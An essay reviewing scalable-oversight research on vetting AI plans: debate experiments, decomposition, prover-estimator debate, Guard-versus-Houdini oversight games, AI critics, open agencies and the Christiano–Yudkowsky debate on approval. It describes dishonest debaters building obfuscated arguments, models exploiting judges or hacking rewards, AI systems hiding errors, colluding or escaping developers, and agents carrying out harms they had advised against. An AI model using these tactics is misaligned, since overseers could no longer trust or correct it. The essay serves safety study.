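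The first experiments with modern language models gave mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and debate made the judge more accurate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covered a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate wasn't clearly better than letting the judge answer alone.

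Debate therefore seems most useful when the debaters have information the judge lacks. It would suit the glove contract, where the planner has information that the supplier will probably go bankrupt, as long as its opponent has that information too.

Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a larger study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each defended one of the statements in three short turns, and the participants chose again.

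| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser, who might be arguing for the false statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped people who began with mistaken beliefs, but individual judges still chose the false statement in about four cases out of ten, compared with five if they had guessed. That would be far too many errors for an operator deciding on an irreversible plan. Results with AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

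*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with a single adviser, even when they started with strong opinions. Unanticipated consequences may be harder to judge, because the operator has no prior opinion about them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, in conversations with AI models, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure. True claims had an advantage only among people who were already confident of the truth.

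Developers can also use debates to train models. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that this training makes models less likely to earn rewards through tricks, compared with ordinary training on another AI's ratings. They also cite research in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so debate training doesn't remove the problem.

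### Splitting the question

Decomposition breaks a question that is too hard for the reviewer into questions she can answer. For example, she may want to know whether a plan leaves any patient without emergency care at night.

1. An AI splits this into smaller questions, such as who responds to emergencies and how the ward reaches each of them.
2. It keeps splitting until a person could answer each question in a minute or two.
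3. People answer the smallest questions, or AI systems answer them as people would.
4. The AI combines the answers, level by level, into an answer to the original question.

Christiano and two colleagues proposed a version called iterated amplification in 2018. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that this method combines answers to easier questions into a training signal for a harder one.

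The way an AI splits a question can hide a harm. One person might confirm that a software update is harmless and another that the on-call room is close enough, while nobody is asked how the ward will reach the cardiologist during the update. The AI could add a question about every pair of steps, but a plan with 100 steps has 4,950 pairs, and some harms arise only when three steps combine.

Full decomposition also takes a lot of work, because splitting every question in two produces about a million questions after 20 levels. A debate can follow a single branch instead. One debater says which half of the argument contains the error, then which half of that half, and after 20 choices the person has only one claim to judge. This works only if the debater knows where the error is.

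### Flaws that neither side can locate

A dishonest debater can exploit that weakness. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports tests of debate with human debaters and judges, many on physics problems. They found that a debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

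Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Splitting the claims into smaller ranges doesn't help, because almost every range the judge examines will contain no factors.

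An honest argument can look the same to the judge as one with a hidden mistake. Suppose an honest debater defends a true conclusion in 1,000 steps, and her opponent insists that one of them is wrong. The judge checks a few steps and finds them correct, as he would if the argument did contain one hidden mistake. Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could probably learn to distrust arguments about factors, but they found it much harder to see any difference in the physics debates.

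They also describe a general method for constructing such arguments. The debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports their answer, then repeats the process to defend that claim. If the answer is wrong, about half of these claims will be false, which gives the debater plenty of false premises to use.

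Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They doubted that arguments of either kind could justify many important decisions. Experts often know things through concepts and experience that they can't break down into short steps for a layperson. A critic might know from hundreds of past hospital reorganisations that a plan will probably kill patients, yet be unable to find the faulty step in the planner's 1,000-step argument that it won't.

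### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a type of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, argues for an answer, and an estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob gives the probability that it is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few smaller ones that would settle it.
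3. Bob gives a probability for each smaller claim.
4. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They then split that claim in the same way.
5. At the last level, a person judges the claim.

In the last round, Alice earns

a × (v − p)

and Bob loses the same amount. Here p is Bob's probability, and v is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not. Alice sets a to 1 if she thinks p is too low, −1 if she thinks it is too high, and 0 otherwise. In earlier rounds, she earns rewards in a similar way by predicting inconsistencies between Bob's probabilities at one level and the next.

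Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing by hiding the flaw. Bob can still say that the original claim is false, because he is certain that one of the ten is wrong.

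Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can prevail on average against a dishonest Alice without needing vastly more computing power than she has. For an honest Alice to be sure of winning, the AI must be able to answer every question in her argument, and the argument must be stable. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability

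ρ × ε

of changing, where ρ is fairly small. Their example is a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Overturning the majority would require errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives ρ a value of 4.

The claim that a plan has no bad consequences is usually much less stable. Suppose a plan is safe only if all of its 100 safeguards work, and one of them, chosen at random, will fail. Each safeguard has only a 1% chance of failing, but the plan is certain to be unsafe, so ρ is at least 100. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of 1/ρ raised to the number of levels in the debate. With four levels, that is 1/256 for the drug and one in 100 million for the safeguards, which would be far too weak a signal for training. A plan that becomes unsafe only if several safeguards fail at once should be easier to defend.

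When no stable argument exists, the method rejects the claim even if it is true. An operator should prefer that to a false approval, even though she may lose some good plans. The guarantees also assume that people judge the final claims correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which was caused by the definition of stability. Their results concern idealised debaters, so they don't show that training real models this way would work.

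### When the planner is much more capable

The planner may outwit helpers that are weaker than it is. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between a "Guard", which tries to maintain oversight, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. They gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven. They then related each model's skill at a game to its general ability and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini whose general rating was 400 points above the Guard's.

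| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help find the player secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its developers | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less impressive than it looks, because choosing a side at random would succeed 50% of the time. These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps in capability make each check easier, but every check must succeed. If three independent checks each work 80% of the time, all three will work only 51% of the time.

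These figures are a warning rather than a forecast, because the games were simple and the researchers told the models to deceive instead of studying deception that arose on its own. Some results were more hopeful. In debate, more capable judges did better, and debaters didn't become harder to judge as they grew more capable. In the coding game, more capable models produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect.

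### Finding harms in plans

Most of these experiments asked people or models to find errors in answers. *Farsight* (2024) comes closer to vetting. It describes a tool that shows people designing an AI application who might use the application, whom it might affect and what harm it might do. For a program that detects abusive messages, the tool suggested that moderators might use the program to remove the messages and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. Many participants quickly thought of possible harms once the tool had named an affected group.

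Participants disagreed about which harms mattered. When the tool suggested that students without a mathematics tutoring app might feel left behind, some considered this important and others thought it irrelevant. The tool prompted people to think of more harms, but a longer list doesn't show that they would foresee the harm that later occurs.

A critic could also point reviewers to a plan's assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Prompts to examine a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI more than prompts to consider "what if" questions, without increasing mental effort. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, the interface that displayed the agent's assumptions made people more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. Asking people to question assumptions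 may work better than displaying them, though the two studies also used different tasks.

None of these three studies planted a harmful side effect in a plan and measured whether an AI critic helped people reject the plan. A hospital that already plants harmful proposals could run this test cheaply by giving half of its reviewers the AI critic's report.

### Shared blind spots and false alarms

A critic may overlook the same things as the planner. If two critics each miss 20% of harmful plans, both will miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss the same plans. Using critics from different developers should help, but many models learn from much the same text, so their errors probably aren't independent.

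Using a very different critic also has a drawback, because it may lack information the planner has. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model both to write answers and to criticise them, so that the critic would have any information the writer had about its mistakes. This approach is good for exposing faults the planner has detected but bad for finding ones it never considered. An operator could use one critic of each kind.

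Critics can also report flaws that don't exist. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans are harmful, and a critic raises a serious objection to 90% of the harmful plans and 20% of the harmless ones. It will object to 9 harmful plans and 198 harmless ones, so fewer than one in twenty of its objections will be to harmful plans. A manager may start to ignore it, or refuse good plans because she assumes it is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people are likely to defer too much to a system they think knows more than they do. Rewarding critics whenever a person accepts their objections would make this worse, since they could learn to write objections that are persuasive but wrong. Rewarding them for objections that hold up when someone investigates would be better.

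Critics may also cope worse than planners with unfamiliar plans. Suppose a critic has proved reliable on plans that last a week, and the planner then learns to plan years ahead. The critic may approve a plan whose harm appears in the third year. Whatever taught the planner to look further ahead could plausibly give the critic the same knowledge, especially if they are parts of the same model and learn from the same data. But people can train and test a critic's reports only on harms they can confirm, so they would have to judge its honesty about three-year plans from its record on shorter ones.

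### Competing planners and separate evaluators

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes replacing opaque, unitary agents with "open agencies" instead of adding a critic to a single powerful planner. Several AI systems produce competing plans, other systems evaluate them, people choose one, and further systems carry it out. No single AI handles all of the goal-setting, planning, reporting and action.

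Suppose three planners suggest ways to shorten the wait at the diabetes clinic. The first suggests moving the clinic across town, the second opening it in the evenings, and the third hiring two more nurses. If the projected wait is far shorter under the first plan than under the others, the manager has a reason to ask why, even if she has never considered whether patients can reach the new site by bus. She can also ask an evaluator that didn't help write the plan.

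The systems might still collude, but keeping them separate makes this harder. An evaluator that doesn't change from one task to the next can't negotiate with a planner, and the manager can question each system without telling the others. She can also replace a faulty system without replacing the others. These advantages shrink if all the systems are copies of one model, since copies could favour each other's plans without communicating.

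Critics argue that this approach leaves the hardest problem inside the planner. A planner capable of devising plans that change the world may already be dangerous, and with a less capable one the agency may be too weak to matter. This objection is serious for the most ambitious tasks but much less so for a hospital, where ordinary competence would be useful. Even there, somebody has to decide what the evaluators measure. If they compare only waiting times and costs, the move across town may score best because patients stop coming.

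## Whether approval still requires full human values in the AI

The manager could fix that comparison by telling the evaluators to count how many patients the clinic still treats. But that would put one more human value into the AI, and her right to refuse plans was supposed to make that unnecessary. How many human values the AI still needs depends on what happens to a plan before she reads it.

### Where human values can enter

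| Where the values are | What they do there | What happens at the clinic without them |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | Lead her to refuse plans with bad results | The move goes ahead because nobody objects |
| The search for plans | Keep most bad plans from reaching her | Nearly every proposal drives patients away |
| The report | Pick out the consequences she would mind | She reads about the parking but not the buses |
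| A prediction of her approval | Answer for her when nobody asks her | The AI moves the clinic on a wrong guess |

How much an AI must know about human values depends on its task. In the story of the burning building, the user would accept the family dog's death to save their mother. An AI that only reports a plan's consequences has to know that people mind when dogs die, so that it mentions the dog. It doesn't have to know how much the user values the dog's life relative to the mother's, because the user makes that judgment. An AI that searches for plans needs at least a rough idea of those relative values, or it will keep proposing ways to save the dog. An AI that predicts the user's approval and acts on the prediction has to know whether the user would accept the dog's death to save their mother.

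Karnofsky's tool relied mostly on the reviewer. This requires the least effort from the designers, but it only works if the search finds enough good plans.

### Why the planner must already be selective

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose reviewers approve every good plan and 1% of bad ones, and an AI proposes 1,000 plans. If half are good, the reviewers approve 500 good plans and 5 bad ones, so about 1% of the approved plans are bad. If only one is good, equally careful reviewers approve it and about 10 bad ones, so about 91% of the approved plans are bad.

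In general, if g is the share of proposals that are good and m is the share of bad plans that reviewers wrongly approve, the ratio of bad plans to good ones among those approved is

m × (1 − g)/g

A reviewer with an m of 1% therefore makes this ratio 100 times smaller than it was among the proposals. But if a planner's bad plans outnumber its good ones by 999 to 1, approved bad plans would still outnumber approved good ones by about 10 to 1. The manager would also have to read about 90 plans for each one she approved.

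The formula also gives the share of proposals that must be good for no more than 1% of approved plans to be bad. In Anthropic's tests, its automatic checker let through about 11% of planted dangerous commands, and its human testers let through about 86%. The table uses these rates, but the tests involved single commands, so it only illustrates what similar error rates would mean for plans.

| Bad plans wrongly approved | Good proposals needed |
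|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 11% | 92% |
| 86% | 99% |

With reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the planner would have to be almost as reliable as the result they wanted. The safety of a check depends on how selective the planner already is, and something other than the check has to make it selective. The calculation also assumes that m stays fixed, but m will change if the AI chooses plans because they are likely to be approved.

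### The "Do What I Mean" levels

Arbital's Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy has six levels of knowledge about the user's wishes. At the diabetes clinic, they would look something like this:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| No understanding of intentions | Proposes turning patients away, and leaves the manager to vet each effect separately |
| Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | Knows that people care about health, so it mostly proposes plans that keep treating patients |
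| Do What You Know I Understood | Notices that the manager expects patients to reach the new site, and tells her that many won't |
| Do What I Know I Mean | Infers from a model of her psychology that she wants shorter waits so that patients get treated sooner |
| Do What I Don't Know I Mean | Works out that she would drop the plan if she knew some further fact, and warns her |
| Extrapolated volition | Does what she, or everyone, would have asked for if they were as intelligent as the AI |

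Vetting is most useful when the AI knows enough about human values to make good plans common but still gets some things wrong. The reviewer is least likely to succeed if the AI has none of these values and she must supply them all, and she has nothing to add if it already has all of them. Arbital gives the example of an AI with a general notion of health, which would need fewer rounds of questions to produce a cancer operation that seals the blood vessels it cuts.

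Moving up the scale has drawbacks, because a detailed model of human wishes is hard to train and easy to break. According to Arbital, this is more dangerous if the model writes the plans than if it only flags problems in plans from a simpler system. When the model writes the plans, its errors determine which ones the reviewer sees, whereas a missed flag still leaves her with a plan that the simpler system produced for ordinary reasons.

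An AI that predicts people accurately is also better equipped to deceive them if something else goes wrong with it. Arbital raises the concern that even the AI's questions could harm the user, for example by asking whether she wants to stare at a glowing spiral because a much smarter version of her would. One response is what Arbital calls a "behaviorist genie", an AI that understands the material world very well but models human minds little or not at all. Such an AI would be poorly equipped to manipulate the user, but it also couldn't tell what she had failed to anticipate.

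### The case for full values

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay argues that the system searching for plans must itself have human values. He called wishes "leaky generalizations" of a person's whole morality, because each one leaves out most of the reasons behind it. A genie needs all of those reasons to be safe, and once it has them, it doesn't need a wish. On this view, if a reviewer regularly finds things to refuse, that is evidence that the planner is missing values, and she has no reason to think she has found every case.

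The base-rate example supports him. If the planner knows nothing about what people want, good plans may be so rare that most of the plans even an excellent reviewer approves are bad.

But Yudkowsky also wrote that people can't predict which of their values a plan will depend on, "especially" when the wish is long-term or wide-ranging, so his argument is weaker for short, narrow tasks. Someone who wants a car painted can be fairly confident that the plan won't depend on their views about Bach, as long as the AI doesn't paint it in some bizarre way.

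### Leaving most of the world alone

By the time of the Arbital discussion, Yudkowsky thought an AI could probably manage such a task with much less than full human values. In his example, a cautious genie might safely make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It would try not to affect anything it didn't have to, then tell the user about any large effects it still expected. He accepted that it would avoid some harmless effects and ask some unnecessary questions.

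A simple model shows how much this could help. Suppose that a plan is good only if every change it makes is acceptable, and that anything it leaves alone stays acceptable. The AI has the same chance of getting each change right, independently of the others, and the reviewer again approves 1% of bad plans.

| Changes in the plan | Chance of getting each one right | Good plans | Approved plans that are bad |
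|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.6% | 63% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 61% | 0.6% |

If a plan changes only two things, the AI can guess blindly about what people want and still leave the reviewer with a manageable job. With ten changes, blind guessing is disastrous, but an AI that is right 95% of the time is good enough. With a hundred changes, it has to be right about 99.5% of the time. So approval doesn't require full human values for a small task, but the more a plan changes, the closer the AI has to come to having them. The model understates how accurate the AI must be for large plans, because a real reviewer would probably miss more in a plan with a hundred changes than in one with two.

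Low-impact planning limits the number of changes an AI makes. Conservatism, a method described on Arbital, is meant to get the remaining changes right without a full account of human values. For example, an AI that has seen twenty good burritos should make another one very similar to them. Nobody has to show it a poisonous burrito labelled "bad", because a poisonous burrito would be unlike the examples. A conservative planner would also cook the burrito instead of building it with nanotechnology, since people already cook burritos.

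The AI would still have to notice when its examples fit more than one idea. In Arbital's illustration, an AI learns to recognise camouflaged tanks from photographs, but all the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of empty forest on cloudy days. A cautious AI would see that "tanks" and "sunny days" both fit, and ask which one the user meant.

Conservatism is better suited to making burritos than to planning for hospitals. A hospital asks for a new plan because the old ones aren't working, and a plan very like the old ones may not shorten the wait. The AI would also leave in place anything in the current system that already harms patients, since it would have no reason to change it.

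Christiano doubted that the low-impact approach was any easier than his own. He saw little hope of telling an AI to avoid harm without having it predict what the user would consider harmful. Yudkowsky himself allowed that almost all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its designers specify. In that case, he thought, an AI with full human values might be only 1% harder to build than a cautious genie.

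### Acting on predicted approval

In Christiano's alternative, the AI relies on a prediction of human judgment for its values. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes a person called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself, so he can oversee many such agents at once. Arthur can also decide in a fraction of a second, using its estimate of how Hugh would rate the action after hours of thought.

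Arthur only needs to know what Hugh would say about the next step, whereas an AI that pursues a goal has to judge whole futures. Christiano thought this difference made mistakes less dangerous. If Hugh evaluates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly too, but he doesn't pursue a mistaken version of Hugh's values against Hugh's wishes. But an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, since people would correct it.

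Whether Arthur acts safely can depend on how Hugh rates his actions. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for an unnecessary detour, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, so Arthur takes the detour. For the same reason, an AI should predict how strongly a manager would object as well as whether they would approve, because a 1% chance of a furious refusal should count for more than a 1% chance of a mild one.

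The prediction also depends on what the imagined person knows. The AI might predict that the clinic's manager would approve the plan after reading about the consulting rooms and the parking, but reject it if she understood that a quarter of the patients would stop coming. Christiano's definition uses the well-informed answer, since Hugh understands the situation and has time to think. But most approvals that developers can collect for training come from people who had only the summary.

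Christiano suggested a partial remedy in a discussion about a burrito-making AI on the page about open problems: a more powerful judge could evaluate about 1% of the AI's work. The judge could then use 50 times as much computing power as the maker for each item it checked, while increasing the total computing power used by only half. Yudkowsky asked about poisons unknown to the judge's builders. Christiano replied that the judge could evaluate steps before the AI took them and examine the AI's own calculations, but he called finding a way for the judge to win the biggest open problem for his approach.

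Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects the training methods that Christiano proposed for approval-directed agents, but he returned to the idea of such agents in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). Following Abram Demski, he explains the appeal of relying on a person's current approval. An AI that seeks her future approval could get it by brainwashing her, whereas one that asks what she thinks of the plan now would reject brainwashing because she would hate the idea.

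Byrnes argues that a person can't inspect the billions of plans an AI might consider, so the AI needs a learned imitation of that person, which may give different answers. Byrnes also argues that even an accurate imitation is limited by the person's knowledge. If the AI considers an exotic physics experiment the person has never heard of, the imitation can't determine whether to approve it. The same problem arises with unanticipated consequences, because an accurate imitation will miss them too if the person would.

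People sometimes behave similarly. Someone who admires an honest person may refuse to tell a lie that would win that person's praise, because he feels ashamed when he imagines what that person would think of the lie. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a capable mind can work this way, but he says he doesn't know whether it leads to a safe AI. A commenter pointed out that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it. Occasionally asking the real person would partly correct the drift.

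### The pseudo-genie

Christiano proposed a "pseudo-genie", a machine that consults a person only occasionally, to isolate what human involvement adds to a genie that is safe when people take part.

His weak claim was that the pseudo-genie won't fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed too. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this but expected that the genies people would want to build couldn't predict reliably at the most critical moments.

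The strong claim was that, if the person behaves sensibly, only a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong could cause a catastrophe that the original genie would have avoided. This claim matters more because every predictor makes some errors. Christiano argued that most errors would be harmless. He fully expected the machine not to predict that he would give an order leading to his own death, except in rare cases, such as when he had agreed to die. Arbital's *Act based agents* similarly says that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to know that a user wouldn't approve of being killed. Christiano asked whether losing control of one's machines was really so much subtler than dying.

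Yudkowsky replied that reasonable errors can add up. He imagined a genie whose user checks a plan from ten angles. Suppose the user has a 60% chance of missing a fault on each check, independently. A pseudo-genie that always acts on the most likely answer will predict ten misses, but a real user would catch the fault at least once in more than 99% of cases. Drawing each answer at random according to its probability would fix this example. Yudkowsky thought the exact case unlikely, because a user who misses the fault on one check will probably miss it on others. He worried more about small differences that accumulate over a very long series of predictions.

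Yudkowsky's larger objection was that Christiano had assumed the hardest part. Writing down a useful AI design that would never kill anyone except through a mistaken prediction would already solve the problem in principle. He expected any actual design to find some extreme proposal that the user would approve by mistake, so the user would die even though the AI had predicted the approval correctly.

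Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what people contribute. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's genie needed people for their abilities, such as understanding other people, so an AI that surpassed humans at everything would have no reason to consult them. Yudkowsky agreed about early genies, but thought that with later ones people would still have to settle questions that intelligence alone doesn't answer, such as what to value and how readily to give in to blackmail.

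On ordinary vetting, Christiano and Yudkowsky are closer than they seem. Christiano recommended that Hugh, the human, sometimes make Arthur, the AI, consult him when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows the answer. Arthur will then also ask when he wrongly thinks he knows. A hospital could let an AI predict its manager's answers about paint colours and staff rotas, but require it to ask her before closing a ward. Christiano's worry about human effort would apply mostly to the routine decisions, and Yudkowsky's worry about errors mostly to decisions like closing a ward.

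### What language models change

When Yudkowsky and Christiano had this discussion, no AI could talk sensibly about whether a hospital should turn patients away. In 2023, AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4's ability to do so should change people's minds about part of the problem.

Barnett distinguished an AI that understands human values from one that gives people a usable way to evaluate outcomes. An AI might understand values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, not what they literally said. He concluded that people would soon be able to describe an outcome to a model and get a verdict about as good as an average person's. If so, nobody would have to write down the table of verdicts that the Outcome Pump's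 user needed.

Barnett claimed that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had treated two problems as hard, specifying what people value and getting an AI to pursue it, and that the first now looked easier. He cited a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares, a researcher at the institute, called it fairly realistic that Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room after being told to fill a cauldron. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like that. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that the institute's researchers had expected AI never to understand them.

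Yudkowsky answered that the hard part was getting the right values into an AI's preferences, not getting it to predict human judgments. He made the same point later in his note on the wishes essay. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful parts but don't bring anyone much closer to building the machine.

Others who took his side argued that experience corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its bad preferences. An AI with a faulty picture of how patients travel will make wrong forecasts, and those errors give it a reason to improve. But an AI that doesn't care whether patients get treated can forecast just as well as one that does. Critics replied that training can correct preferences too, because developers can penalise callous behaviour as easily as false statements. That is true of callousness that developers recognise,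 but it is much less reassuring about unanticipated consequences, which they don't know to penalise.

One sceptic pointed out that "phone a stranger and ask what's good" is also a very short instruction, and nobody thinks it makes a powerful AI safe. A defender of Barnett's view answered that a stranger is slow and doesn't know the context, while an AI can consult a language model at every step and give it all the information the planner has. That answer is good for hospital plans but weaker for plans far beyond the model's understanding, because the model could judge those little better than the stranger could.

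A model can flag bad consequences for a manager without wanting good ones, as long as it reports its judgments honestly, so vetting requires less than either side was arguing about. Barnett's argument therefore supports using language models to choose what to report and to screen plans before a person sees them, even if Yudkowsky is right about preferences. But a model that judges as well as an average person also has the same limits. GPT-4 would presumably call the clinic's move a bad idea if told that a quarter of the patients would stop coming, but it might well approve, as the manager would, if told only about the extra rooms and the parking.

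### Judging a plan and acting on the judgment

Evidence from 2026 suggests that models can judge some harms better than inattentive people, since Anthropic's automatic checker caught far more of the planted commands than its human testers did. The danger was visible in the text of each command, though, so the result is weak evidence about harms that someone must first discover. Good judgment also depends on good forecasts, and nearly all the models in *CivWorldBench* were poor at predicting the size of an effect. A model with excellent values would still approve a harmful plan if it misjudged how many people the plan would hurt.

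Models are also less reliable when they have to act on their judgments. The agents in the *SEAM* experiments often carried out harmful tasks that the underlying model had advised against when asked directly. This doesn't show that the models had bad preferences, since an agent may lose track of a danger while it works through a long series of screens. But the harm to a hospital's patients is the same whether the agent was indifferent or distracted.

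It therefore matters whether a developer uses the model's knowledge of values to restrain the agent or to check its plans. Suppose a model recognises 90 out of 100 harmful plans when asked directly, but as an agent carries out 40% of those 90 anyway. If the hospital relies on the agent to restrain itself, 46 harmful plans go through, the 10 it can't recognise and 36 that it can. If a separate copy of the model judges each plan first and can block it, only the 10 go through. The manager can then look for those 10, although they are likely to be the ones she would find hardest to recognise too.

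People still dispute whether training can give an AI the right preferences. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to aim an AI at particular things in the world instead of at measurements that stand in for them. In the discussion of *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, the writer called this argument weak, but withdrew the passage criticising it after finding it hard to explain what was wrong with the argument. The writer also conceded that models might exploit tiny differences between the measurements and the real things.
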